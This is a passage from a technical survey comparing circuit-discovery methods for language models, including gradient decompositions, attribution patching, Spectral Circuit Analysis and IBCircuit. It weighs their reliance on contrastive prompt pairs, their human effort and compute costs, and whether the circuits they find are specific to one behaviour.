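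In a nonlinear network, adding the reversed gradient may not fully cancel what the two inputs share. Suppose f = w₁x₁(1 + w₂x₂), with the same weights and inputs. The outputs are still 2 and 1, but the first gradient is (2, 1) and the reversed second gradient is (−1, 0), which add up to (1, 1). The entry for w₁ has halved instead of vanishing, because w₁ now also scales the part of the output that differs between the inputs. Attribution patching still gives w₁x₁ a score of zero, which is also reasonable because this activation is the same on both inputs.

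This could even be an advantage. Patching with the Alex sentence misses the previous-token heads in the IOI circuit because their activations are the same in both runs. But a weight's gradient also depends on how later components use its output, and this differs between the runs. The induction heads use the record left by the previous-token heads only when a name repeats. The summed gradient could therefore pick up the previous-token heads in principle, though nobody has measured how strongly.

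A small set of pairs also limits what the decomposition can find. Each pair gives one summed gradient, and n gradients span at most n independent directions, however many weights the model has. Fifty pairs therefore give at most 50 independent directions, and probably far fewer if they are all built from one template.

### Taking the reference from another model

In the two-model version, with model A under study and model B supplying the reference, the gradient is

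g = J_A(x)ᵀ (f_A(x) − f_B(x)).

Only B's output matters, so B can have a different architecture as long as the outputs are comparable. Inputs on which the models agree contribute nothing, so L3D would concentrate on the inputs where they disagree. That would be useful for studying how further training changed a model's behaviour.

Reversing the comparison doesn't solve the problem of shared weights. Suppose both models compute w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights (1, 1) in A and (1, 3) in B. On the input (1, 1) the outputs are 2 and 4, so the gradient is (−2, −2), even though the models differ only in w₂. The reversed gradient, taken in B's weights, is (2, 2). The two gradients cancel because a linear model has the same Jacobian whatever its weights are, so adding them loses all the information.

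More varied inputs solve the problem here. On (1, −1) the outputs are 0 and −2, and the gradient is (2, −2). Adding the gradients for the two inputs gives (0, −4), which isolates w₂. The negative sign means that raising w₂ would bring A closer to B. The two-model version therefore needs inputs that vary the shared parts independently, rather than inputs matched in pairs.

If B is a further-trained copy of A, subtracting A's weights from B's gives the exact change, (0, 2), without using gradients. To be useful, a decomposition would have to provide more than this difference, for example by splitting the change into parts that affect different inputs.

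Curated data could also be used after the decomposition. Chrisman and colleagues propose finding the subnetworks involved in an unwanted behaviour, such as sycophancy, and then fine-tuning the model on curated examples while letting the weights move only along those subnetworks' directions. This would avoid training L3D on data with too little variety, but it depends on the original decomposition containing the right directions.

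### The closest experiments

Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, come close to testing curated pairs, but they vary the answer instead of the input. For a text that continues with "she", they compute the parameter gradient of the loss once with "she" as the correct next word and once with "he", then subtract one from the other. If the loss is the negative log probability of the correct word, the result is again the parameter gradient of the logit difference, apart from its sign, so L3D would receive much the same gradient from one-way curated pairs.

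This subtraction removes weights that raise both answers equally, such as those that make any pronoun more likely. It doesn't remove weights that the model uses equally on texts about men and texts about women, because both gradients come from the same text.

Drechsel and Herbold then reduce the gradients for each behaviour to one direction in the weights, using one of two methods. Contrastive Gradient Addition (CGA) averages them. GRADIEND trains a small network that compresses a gradient into a single number between −1 and 1 and uses that number to predict the difference between the two gradients. This makes GRADIEND similar to L3D with one subnetwork.

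They also applied averaging and the learned compression to activations and to gradients with respect to activations, which gave six methods in all. They compared the methods on 15 tasks, including IOI, in ten language models. They tested detection, which is how well a direction distinguishes examples of a concept, and intervention, which is how much pushing the model along the direction changes its behaviour.

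Methods based on activations were best at detection, and most gradient methods were better at intervention. CGA, the plain average of parameter gradients, was the strongest method for intervention overall. Replacing averages with the learned compression consistently made detection worse and didn't consistently improve intervention. Averaging gradients with respect to activations gave most of the benefit without changing the weights.

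These results suggest that an average might find a single behaviour as well as L3D does, so any test of L3D with curated pairs should include the average as a baseline. L3D would be more useful if the behaviour had several parts that varied from pair to pair.

Some evidence suggests that contrasting inputs helps even when they aren't matched one to one. *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026) looks for circuits that respond to different measures of an example's usefulness. It contrasts a group of high-scoring inputs with a group of low-scoring ones to reduce the influence of what they all share, such as reading comprehension and answer formatting. Signals from this contrast consistently gave better results than signals from either group alone. The circuits for different measures were also reasonably distinct, with an overlap below 0.56 between any two,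 where 1 means that they contain the same connections.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decompose a model's weights for a chosen set of inputs, without using pairs or L3D's gradients. Their method finds only the pieces of the weights that process those inputs, while one large "catch-all" component handles all other data. This takes much less computing power than decomposing the whole model. They report that the method recovers reproducible circuits in language models, and they extracted a smaller model that handles only CSS, the language that describes how web pages look.

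Including other data should reduce the risk of mixing a behaviour with the other processing that accompanies it. But the target is still a set of inputs rather than a difference between inputs, so the components that process sentences like the one about Mary and John presumably include some that handle English grammar in general.

### Spectral Circuit Analysis

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much can be learned from the gradient of a task metric. It introduces Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), a method for finding circuits without corrupted prompts. SCA is based on the idea that rewording a prompt changes the details of its gradient but not the part that reflects the task.

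SCA ranks "units". In GPT-2 Small there are 168, made up of the 144 attention heads and two matrices from each of the 12 MLP layers. A head's unit contains its value and output weights, which determine what information it moves, but not the query and key weights, which determine where it attends. The method has three stages:

1. **Collect gradients.** Take 100 examples of the task and write five paraphrases of each. Compute the parameter gradient of the task's metric for every paraphrase, and average the five.
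2. **Decompose them.** Divide the model into 24 blocks, each containing the attention heads or the MLP matrices of one layer. Apply SVD to the 100 averaged gradients within each block, and keep the fewest directions that account for 95% of their total squared length.
3. **Score the units.** Multiply the consistency of a block by each unit's share of the directions kept for that block.

To measure consistency, SCA rescales each example's gradient to length 1, averages the rescaled gradients and takes the length of the average. The result is 1 if all the gradients point the same way and close to 0 if they mostly cancel. A unit's share is the sum of its squared entries in the kept directions, divided by its number of weights so that large units don't score highly just because of their size.

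For example, suppose a block has two units of one weight each, and SCA keeps the single direction (0.6, 0.8). The shares are 0.36 and 0.64. If the block's consistency is 0.5, the scores are 0.18 and 0.32.

The result is a ranking of components, like EAP's, but SCA produces it by decomposing parameter gradients. Every direction that SCA keeps counts equally in the shares, however much of the gradients it explains, so a block that needs many directions has a larger total to divide than a block that needs one. This equal weighting seems at odds with Zhang and colleagues' argument that the leading directions contain the task's signal.

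### How SCA compares with attribution patching

Zhang and colleagues compared SCA with EAP, EAP-IG and a version of EAP-IG that uses KL divergence on twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. They patched the top K heads in each ranking and measured how much of the gap between clean and corrupted behaviour remained, from 1 with no heads patched to 0 with all of them patched. A good ranking makes this score fall quickly as K increases. The paper describes the patching as noising in some places and denoising in another, so it isn't clear whether the score reflects which heads are necessary or which are sufficient.

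In GPT-2 Small, SCA roughly matched the three EAP methods on nine of the twelve tasks, and on four of those nine it did better than all of them within the first ten heads. On the remaining three tasks, SCA needed about 20 to 40 heads to bring the score down to 0.2, while the two EAP-IG methods needed 5 to 15.

The results for Pythia-160M were weaker. Zhang and colleagues count six tasks as comparable, but on one of them SCA needed about 40 heads to reach zero, while the EAP methods needed about 10. SCA was clearly slower on three other tasks and erratic on a fourth. On the last two tasks, which involve comparing numbers, every method's scores were unstable, probably because the clean and corrupted results were too close together.

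The SVD seems to matter. Zhang and colleagues also ranked units by the size of the same gradients and by how consistently those gradients pointed in one direction. Neither simpler ranking did as well as SCA overall, and ranking by consistency was often no better than chance.

On IOI, all of SCA's top ten heads belonged to Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit, as did EAP-IG's. Ten heads chosen at random would include about two from the circuit. In a separate test with three random seeds, the average was 9.3 out of 10. SCA ranked the name movers higher than EAP-IG did, at an average position of 2.3 compared with 6.3.

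SCA did worse further down the list. Average precision, which is 1 if all 26 heads come first and about 0.18 for a random ranking, was 0.69 for SCA and between 0.86 and 0.89 for the EAP methods. Most of the gap came from induction and duplicate-token heads, which SCA tended to miss, possibly because these heads produce a different signal when a name repeats. EAP multiplies by that difference, but SCA uses only sentences where a name repeats.

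The number of paraphrases had little effect. In the test with three seeds, average precision was 0.68 with two paraphrases, 0.66 with five and 0.65 with fifteen. If averaging over paraphrases removed a lot of irrelevant variation, using more should have helped. Zhang and colleagues don't report a result for a single wording, so it isn't clear whether paraphrases help at all. The 100 different examples may already provide enough variety.

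### Does SCA need less supervision?

Zhang and colleagues say that SCA needs "strictly less supervision" than attribution patching. The claim is true of the corrupted prompts, which SCA doesn't use to produce its ranking, but someone still has to choose the task, supply the examples and define a metric.

The metric often contains the contrast that the corrupted prompt would have supplied. In one task, the model completes "Ashgabat, the capital of", and the corrupted prompt replaces Ashgabat with Thimphu. The logit difference is the score for Turkmenistan minus the score for Bhutan, the corrupted prompt's answer. Giving L3D one-way curated pairs would also move the contrast from the input to the metric.

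Unlike patching, SCA also needs paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues had a language model draft templates, then checked them by hand and with scripts. Each paraphrase had to end in the same token as the original and avoid words that would give away the answer. They also checked that the clean and corrupted versions of each paraphrase differed only in the intended detail.

They still had to build matched pairs to score the rankings. Someone willing to trust SCA could skip this step, but would then have no patching test of whether the highest-ranked heads mattered.

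SCA is quick on small models, taking up to three minutes on GPT-2 Small. But it stores a full gradient for each example, and a run there used about 50 GB of ordinary memory and 80 GB of temporary storage. At four bytes per weight, 100 gradients of a model with a billion weights would need 400 GB. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method will need changes to handle models of that size.

### Comparing tasks instead of inputs

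SCA has no corrupted prompt to subtract, so its ranking for a task can include components that the model uses for almost everything. Zhang and colleagues try to identify these components by comparing tasks.

For each unit, they measure how much the directions that SCA found for one task overlap with those for another, giving more weight to units important for both. They then label units as universal, shared by a family of similar tasks, specific to one task, or mixed. To check the labels, they restrict the residual stream to a group's directions, measure the gain in the logit difference (the "lift"), and compare it with the lift from random groups of the same size.

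Nine universal heads were found in the first three layers of GPT-2 Small. They produced a positive lift on all twelve tasks, from 0.86 to 4.51, which is consistent with early layers doing general work. The table shows the lifts for four narrower groups.

| Group | Target tasks, GPT-2 Small | Largest effect on another task, GPT-2 Small | Target tasks, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing numbers | 0.32, 0.40 | −0.50 (IOI) | 0.63, 0.08 |
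| Subject–verb agreement | 0.53, 0.62, 0.80 | 2.20 (gender bias) | 0.71, 0.60, 0.68 |
| Recalling countries | 0.59, 0.82 | −0.11 (professions) | 0.02, 0.00 |
| IOI | 0.67 | −0.53 (coloured objects) | −0.05 |

The unit for recalling countries is the most convincing example in GPT-2 Small because it clearly affects its two target tasks and hardly affects the others. The rest are less specific than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They write that the two heads for comparing numbers have no notable effect on the other ten tasks, but their table marks the drop of 0.50 on IOI as highly significant. The heads for subject–verb agreement have a larger effect on a pronoun task than on any of the agreement tasks. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that the model reuses agreement machinery for pronouns. That is plausible, but it would mean the heads aren't specific to agreement.

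Six of the seven heads labelled as specific to IOI belong to Wang and colleagues' circuit. Zhang and colleagues call this match strong validation because the procedure did not use IOI as a target, although IOI was one of the twelve tasks and SCA had computed gradients of its logit difference. The match therefore shows that comparing tasks can separate IOI's heads from more general ones, but not that SCA can discover the behaviour without being given the IOI task.

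The labels also depend on the classification thresholds. Zhang and colleagues tested this in an appendix, starting from default thresholds under which no unit counted as specific to one task. Changing one threshold by 20% changed the labels of up to 36 of the 168 units.

Most of these results didn't carry over to Pythia-160M. None of the lifts in the table's last column stands out from those of random groups, and the universal heads no longer helped on every task. The two exceptions were a single head, which produced lifts of 0.30 and 0.39 on the two country tasks with little effect elsewhere, and a group of five units, which raised the result on one of the number tasks by 1.01. The tasks formed nearly the same families in both models, so comparing gradients seems more reliable for finding which tasks are related than for finding the components they share.

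## How much human work does each approach need?

With contrastive pairs, most of the human work comes before the search, because a researcher has to build a dataset for each behaviour. A gradient decomposition can start from ordinary text, so most of the work comes afterwards, when someone has to find out what the components do.

### Building pairs

The researcher has to define each behaviour precisely enough to test, write templates for the matched prompts, choose a metric, and check that the model shows the behaviour. Changing the prompts is fiddly because the unchanged tokens have to stay in the same positions. EAP and its variants subtract one prompt's activations from the other's at each position, so if the researcher replaces "Mary" with a name that the model splits into two tokens, every later word shifts by one position and the method compares activations of different words. Even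 the method in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) requires a matched pair for every prompt and a separate rule for changing the prompts in each of its four tasks.

Seth and colleagues think circuit discovery has been largely confined to a few standard tasks because input pairs are difficult to build. Their toolkit, CircuitKIT, automates part of this work by filling in templates from a spreadsheet and dropping any pair whose halves differ in length. In a test with 334 rows of harmful and benign requests, the length check removed 69. The toolkit can also check whether the model answers correctly often enough and whether each answer is a single token.

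CircuitKIT can write the corrupted prompts automatically, for example by swapping one person's name for another's. This requires the prompt to contain something suitable to swap, and Seth and colleagues warn that prompts about safety may not. They recommend that users write the corrupted versions of those prompts themselves.

It isn't always obvious what to change in the input. According to *Query Circuits* (2025), one benchmark corrupts multiple-choice questions by relabelling the options from (A), (B), (C) and (D) to (1), (2), (3) and (4). The question stays the same, so the pair can show how the model handles the labels but not how it works out the answer.

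It is also hard to know when there are enough templates. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) took 1,000 samples of the same task in different templates, found the most important connections for each one, and concluded that models use different circuits for different templates. Since the number of possible templates is unlimited, the paper suggests that nobody may ever find a complete circuit for a task.

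### An example from logical reasoning

In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible for individual steps in a chain of deductions. Their prompts contain facts such as "Q is true", rules such as "If Q then P", and some worked examples. The model writes out its reasoning one step at a time. In each step it picks one or two known facts, applies a rule to them and adds the conclusion to its list of facts.

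Before building any pairs, the researchers had to decide which parts of this process to study. They sorted the tokens in the reasoning into six types and measured the probabilities four models assigned to them. Most of the tokens with a probability below 0.8 involved one of three decisions: choosing a fact, deciding whether to add another, or choosing a rule. The researchers then wrote four procedures for corrupting a prompt.

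| Part of the prompt | Change | Decision it should affect |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | Replace a fact that the reasoning uses | Which fact to use |
| Two rules | Make a rule that the reasoning uses inapplicable, and rewrite an unused rule so that it applies but needs two facts | Whether to add another fact |
| One rule | Make a rule that the reasoning uses inapplicable | Which rule to apply |
| The worked examples | Search through the facts in a different order, with reasoning of the same length | Which fact to use |

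A program does the rest. It generates a set of problems, corrupts the prompt according to one of the recipes, and keeps the pair only if both prompts have the same structure. It makes at most 10n attempts to produce n pairs.

Once the program that generates pairs works, extra pairs take almost no human effort, so the work depends mainly on the number of behaviours studied. But each behaviour can take a lot of thought. Nguyen and colleagues needed a problem generator, a structure check and four recipes to study three decisions in one kind of puzzle.

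The structure check doesn't show that the model can do the task. On similar problems, Qwen3-8B got about 65% of the reasoning steps right and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about 50%, far below GPT-2 Small's near-perfect accuracy on IOI. If the model gets the clean prompt wrong, researchers can learn little from the pair about how the model reasons correctly. The procedure Nguyen and colleagues describe doesn't remove such pairs.

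### Doing without corrupted prompts

Of the 13 search algorithms in CircuitKIT, 11 require contrastive pairs. The exceptions are IBCircuit and Hsu and colleagues' contextual decomposition.

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, replace the corrupted prompt with noise. For each attention head, the method computes

new activation = λ × original activation + (1 − λ) × noise,

where λ is an adjustable number between 0 and 1. The noise is random, with the same mean and variance as the head's activations over a batch of prompts. Training adjusts all the λs together so that the model's output stays close to the original, while a penalty favours more noise. The heads that keep the highest λs form the circuit. A similar version works on connections.

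Under this formula, the choice of prompts still seems to provide a contrast. If a head has the same activation on every prompt in the batch, the noise equals that activation, so adding it changes nothing. The penalty can then push λ down, and the head drops out of the circuit even if the model's output depends on it. A batch built from IOI templates therefore removes some of the shared computation from the circuit, much as a matched pair does.

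Bian and colleagues tested IBCircuit on GPT-2 Small. On IOI, it recovered the known circuit better than ACDC and attribution patching, and its circuits preserved more of the logit difference unless they contained more than about 90 heads. On Greater-Than, the task of completing a range of years, ACDC recovered the known circuit better. ACDC also preserved the behaviour better in small circuits, but the two methods were about equal above 70 heads. Bian and colleagues suggest that Greater-Than is harder for IBCircuit because it has many correct answers. When they searched for connections instead of heads, IBCircuit did better than ACDC and EAP on both tasks.

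Seth and colleagues got weaker results on IOI with their own version of IBCircuit. They compared the 15 highest-ranked components from each method with 15 heads from the known circuit. They also measured how much of the behaviour remained after they patched everything outside the circuit, with a score of 1 meaning all of it. The times include this evaluation.

| Method | Needs pairs | Known heads found | Behaviour preserved | Time |
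|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Yes | 9 | 1.00 | 66 s |
| EAP-IG | Yes | 9 | 1.00 | 87 s |
| EAP-GP | Yes | 10 | 1.00 | 140 s |
| ACDC | Yes | 2 | 0.21 | 3,322 s |
| IBCircuit | No | 5 | 0.49 | 63 s |
| Contextual decomposition | No | 0 | 0.89 | 25 s |

These results come from a single random seed, and Seth and colleagues attribute ACDC's low scores to the fixed circuit size they imposed. IBCircuit did about as well as EAP-IG in another test, which set everything outside the circuit to zero. Still, apart from ACDC, the two methods that work without pairs found the fewest known heads, so IBCircuit's advantage on IOI may depend on its settings.

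As with Spectral Circuit Analysis, Bian and colleagues needed input pairs only to evaluate their circuits, not to find them. They made the corrupted prompts by replacing the names with arbitrary ones for IOI and changing the last two digits of the starting year to "01" for Greater-Than.

*Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* keeps EAP-IG but makes the corrupted input by adding random noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the start of the model. Noise doesn't change the number of tokens, so the original and corrupted inputs always line up. Noise also suits this paper because the paper studies how useful a whole training example is, and no single word could be swapped to make an example less useful.

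The circuits the paper found strongly affected the examples' usefulness scores. Switching off the top 250 connections, about 0.3% of the total, almost eliminated the correlation between the scores before and after. Switching off random connections left the correlation at about 0.9. But noise damages everything in the input at once, including the grammar and the topic, so it can't isolate one feature as a matched prompt can. The paper had to get its contrast by comparing high-scoring examples with low-scoring ones. It reports no comparison between noise and matched prompts.

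### Reading the components

A decomposition doesn't need contrastive pairs, but the user has to choose settings such as the number of components, usually with no correct answer to check them against. The user may therefore have to run it several times. When Rosser made the sparsity penalty ten times smaller, for example, the number of atoms with a coherence above 0.1 fell from 43 to about 20.

Someone then has to read the results, which for Chrisman and colleagues' language model means five texts for each of 100 subnetworks, or 500 in all. Dead subnetworks don't need to be read, but they use memory and computing time during training.

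Some simple arithmetic gives a sense of the scale. These are illustrative numbers, not measurements:

- A researcher who studies 20 behaviours with 100 pairs each needs 2,000 pairs.
- A researcher who reads 20 examples for each of 500 components has to read 10,000 examples. At 30 seconds each, that takes about 83 hours.
- If only 43 of the 500 components pass a coherence filter, as in Rosser's experiment, the number falls to 860, which takes about 7 hours.

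The totals for pairs and examples aren't directly comparable. A program can produce the 2,000 pairs from 20 sets of templates, so most of the human work is designing and checking those templates. Reading the examples is easier, but someone has to do it for every component, and the examples may not have an obvious theme.

The filter saves a lot of time but could discard useful components. A cutoff of 0.11 instead of 0.1 would have removed Rosser's most effective atom, the one for bulleted lists.

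Someone also has to test whether a component's label is right. Rosser's steering tests required a set of questions for each atom and a rule for detecting the behaviour, much like the prompts and metric that a researcher using pairs has to prepare. However, Rosser needed them only for the atoms that looked worth testing.

### Computing time and memory

EAP needs three passes per pair, or 6,000 passes for 20 behaviours with 100 pairs each. Patching every connection separately would take far more. *Query Circuits* counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 Small and 386,713 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, so 100 pairs for a single behaviour would require over 3 million forward passes in the smaller model and nearly 39 million in the larger one.

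The gradient methods remain quick on somewhat larger models. Seth and colleagues ran EAP-IG on 256 examples in times ranging from 86 seconds on GPT-2 Small to 366 seconds on Phi-2, which has 2.8 billion parameters. IBCircuit is fast on GPT-2 Small, even though Bian and colleagues trained it for 1,300 rounds to find heads and 3,000 to find connections. Its memory use is a bigger problem than its speed, because CircuitKIT's version trains on all the prompts in a single batch and needs more memory as the model grows. For this reason, Seth and colleagues compared all six methods only on GPT-2 Small.

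Memory is also the main difficulty for gradient decompositions, because each gradient has one number for every weight it covers. Rosser's 5,000 gradients each cover 2.2 million weights, so storing them at four bytes per number takes 44 GB. Compressing each gradient to 6,800 numbers reduces this to about 0.14 GB. Uncompressed gradients for all 4 billion weights in the model would take 80,000 GB.

L3D can discard each gradient after using it, but it must store its own directions. Measuring what the subnetworks do also takes time. With 10,000 texts and 10 reference outputs for each, there are 100,000 combinations, each with its own gradient.

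One decomposition covers every component it finds, whereas researchers using contrastive pairs have to start a new search for each behaviour. Decomposition could therefore take less work for studying hundreds of behaviours, provided it finds them. For one behaviour or a few dozen, attribution patching almost certainly takes less. None of these studies ran both approaches on the same model and hardware, so it isn't clear how many behaviours it would take for decomposition to become the less laborious option.

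### What each approach can miss

A researcher can't build pairs for a behaviour nobody has thought of. Rosser's decomposition found two atoms for asking the user to supply missing input, a behaviour that someone listing behaviours to study could easily have left out. Even for a named behaviour, pairs only test the differences the researcher thought of. Nguyen and colleagues' fourth recipe contrasts two orders of searching through the facts, so it could miss heads that the model uses in the same way for both.

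Pairs are much better for rare behaviours. A researcher can write 100 prompts for a behaviour that would come up once in a million ordinary texts. A decomposition depends on how often the behaviour appears in its data, and Rosser warns that 5,000 documents may not cover rare behaviours.

The coherence filter makes this worse. If a behaviour appears in one document in 1,000, Rosser's dataset contains about five examples of it. If an atom's top 20 documents include all five and 15 unrelated ones, only 10 of the 190 pairs among those documents consist of two real examples. Even if the gradients in those 10 pairs match perfectly, and all the other pairs have a similarity of zero, the coherence is only about 0.05. The atom would fail the filter even though its top documents include every example of the behaviour.

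More data would help, because 50,000 documents would contain about 50 examples of the behaviour. But those examples would still make up only 0.1% of the data, so giving the behaviour its own atom would hardly reduce the total error. The researcher could add more examples, but would have to think of the behaviour first.

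## Do the circuits found belong only to the behaviour in question?

A circuit that researchers find for a behaviour may not belong to that behaviour alone. The contrasting inputs may also differ in some other way, such as their format, and the circuit may reflect that difference. The dataset may contain cases that the model handles in different ways, so that the apparent circuit is several circuits combined. A circuit that the behaviour clearly needs may also be just as important for unrelated tasks.

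### Does the contrast isolate one behaviour?

To see how much the choice of contrast matters, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, kept the prompts that show a behaviour fixed and changed only the prompts they compared them with. Their method finds circuits of sparse autoencoder features and uses them to steer a model away from a behaviour. On a given prompt, it draws an edge between two features at successive depths if both are active and they write to the residual stream in similar directions. Each edge then gets a score:

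score = share of target prompts with the edge − share of contrasting prompts with the edge.

The method keeps up to 30 of the highest-scoring edges. At each depth, it averages the directions of the features on those edges to get a steering vector. Saadatinia and colleagues acknowledge that an edge is only an indicator of causal influence, since two features can be active together without one causing the other.

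They ran the test on Gemma-2-2B with two behaviours, toxic language and sycophancy (agreeing with any view the user expresses). In the table, "edges" is the number of edges shared with the original circuit divided by the number in either circuit, and "vectors" is the cosine similarity of the steering vectors. "Effect" is how much steering lowered the probability of the behaviour.

| Contrasting prompts | Toxicity: edges | Vectors | Effect | Sycophancy: edges | Vectors | Effect |
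|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.167 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| New sample, same domain | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.191 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.014 |
| Wikipedia text | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.170 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Other web text | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.118 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0 |

Unrelated web text gave an almost entirely different set of edges for toxicity, but steering still worked. For sycophancy, unrelated text made the method useless.

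This is probably because the sycophancy prompts are all multiple-choice questions. Suppose one edge responds to the answer options and appears on every target prompt, while another responds to the user's opinion and appears on 60% of them. Neither appears in Wikipedia articles, so they score 1 and 0.6, and format-related edges take most of the 30 places. If the contrasting prompts are also multiple-choice questions, the first edge scores zero and drops out. Toxicity depends much less on format. Most ordinary web text isn't toxic, so almost any harmless text can serve as a contrast.

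Sharing a format may not be enough, though. The effect on sycophancy fell from 0.070 to 0.014 when Saadatinia and colleagues used a new sample of contrasting prompts from the same domain. They don't explain this drop, and the effect stayed at about 0.07 when they randomly redrew both groups of prompts.

The toxicity results also show that a steering vector can be much more stable than the circuit behind it. Different features can point in similar directions, so their average changes less than the list of edges does. A rough contrast may therefore be enough to steer the model, but it is not enough to identify which features are in the circuit.

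### Does one task have one circuit?

A well-matched pair controls for format, but it can't show whether the model handles every pair in the dataset the same way. Most methods average the scores over all the pairs and return a single circuit, which would hide any differences.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* demonstrates the problem by deliberately mixing two tasks. One was addition, as in "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and must then name the object in one of them. The researchers ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, kept the top 5% of connections, and measured faithfulness, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit.

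| Prompts for finding the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two specialized circuits fail on each other's tasks, but the mixed circuit does at least as well as either of them, so its faithfulness gives no sign that it combines two mechanisms. Of its connections, 28% appear in both specialized circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for entity binding, and 2% in neither. This model has around a million connections, so a 5% circuit has about 50,000, which is plenty for two mechanisms.

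The researchers then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter but not the rule that determines the answer. For each pair of variants, they checked whether the circuit found for one was as faithful on the other as that variant's own circuit, allowing for noise. They made 136 comparisons across three models.

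| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the circuits transferred in both directions. This overstates how often the mechanisms differ, because any shortfall larger than the noise counts as a failure, and because one-way transfer may only mean that a harder variant needs everything an easier one needs and more. In Llama, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but a circuit for two didn't work for three. The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the 136 comparisons.

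The seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction are better evidence of separate mechanisms, but their circuits still overlapped considerably. Their median overlap was 0.45, compared with 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways.

Some of the losses were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 when the model had to recall the eighth.

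### Grouping the examples before searching

The paper's remedy is to sort the examples into groups before looking for circuits:

1. Use EAP-IG to score every connection on each example separately.
2. For each example, note which connections account for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs. This gives a list of ones and zeros.
3. Compress each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the lists vary most.
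4. Cluster the examples with k-means, which puts each one in the group with the nearest average.
5. Find a circuit for each group in the usual way.

The clustering worked well on mixtures of different tasks. In all three mixtures, each cluster contained examples from only one task. In GPT-2 Small, a mixture of IOI and sequence completion produced four clusters of IOI prompts and three of sequence-completion prompts.

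Within a task, the results were less clear. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits failed in both directions, the clusters mostly separated the two variants. But only four of these pairs produced circuits that each clearly covered a different variant, and splitting the examples at random also produced a visible boundary in two of the seven. For the other pairs, clustering wasn't consistently better than a random split. Clustering may detect real differences between mechanisms only when they are large.

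The grouping needs no labels for individual examples, but the method still relies on matched pairs to score the connections and to measure faithfulness. Within tasks, the researchers also set the number of clusters to the number of variants they had written, because the automatic method split the examples too finely.

### One circuit for every prompt

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) avoids averaging by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt. Its method, ACC++, uses a single forward pass and needs no corrupted prompts, but someone still has to choose the prompt and the answer to explain. The method starts with the components that directly affect that answer's score and works backwards to find what made each attention head attend where it did.

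Before softmax, a head's attention score is

score = x_dᵀ Ω x_s,

where x_d is the residual stream at the token that attends, x_s is the residual stream at the token it attends to, and Ω combines the head's query and key weights. Singular value decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions. ACC++ treats what each earlier component writes along one of these directions as a possible "signal" to the head. It ranks the signals by their estimated effect on the head's attention and removes them in that order until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become the edges of the circuit.

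Franco and colleagues traced IOI prompts with two name orders and 15 wordings, and clustered the resulting circuits by the signals they shared. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two clusters, depending on whether the correct name came first or second in the sentence. The wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, the clusters depended mostly on the wording.

The two clusters in GPT-2 Small share many heads and signals, but one of the name movers (the heads that copy the right name) receives very different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark Kelly as the second item in a pair, which draws the name mover's attention to her. When the right name comes first, this cue isn't available, and the name mover relies on more general signals about repeated or parallel structure. A circuit that lists only heads would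 not show this difference.

A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. In an automatic check, the descriptions fitted real examples better than random ones for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small but only 31% in Gemma-2-2B. The method also doesn't trace what causes an MLP layer's signals, so it could miss differences that arise there.

Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern in mGPT, a multilingual model, where circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts clustered first by name order and then by language. The model reused components across languages, but some of the signals between components were specific to one language. Whether a task has one circuit or several therefore depends partly on whether a circuit is defined as a set of components or also includes the signals between them.

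### Does the circuit matter for other tasks?

The most direct test is to remove one task's circuit and see how well the model still performs the other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this for six tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about object colours, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions.

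For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored the model's parts with EAP-IG or RelP and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consists of the parts that made this cut in at least half of its examples. They then measured two properties:

- **Consistency** is the share of an example's own circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit, averaged over the examples.
- **The specificity gap** is the drop in a task's accuracy when they remove its own circuit, minus the average drop when they remove each of the other five tasks' circuits.

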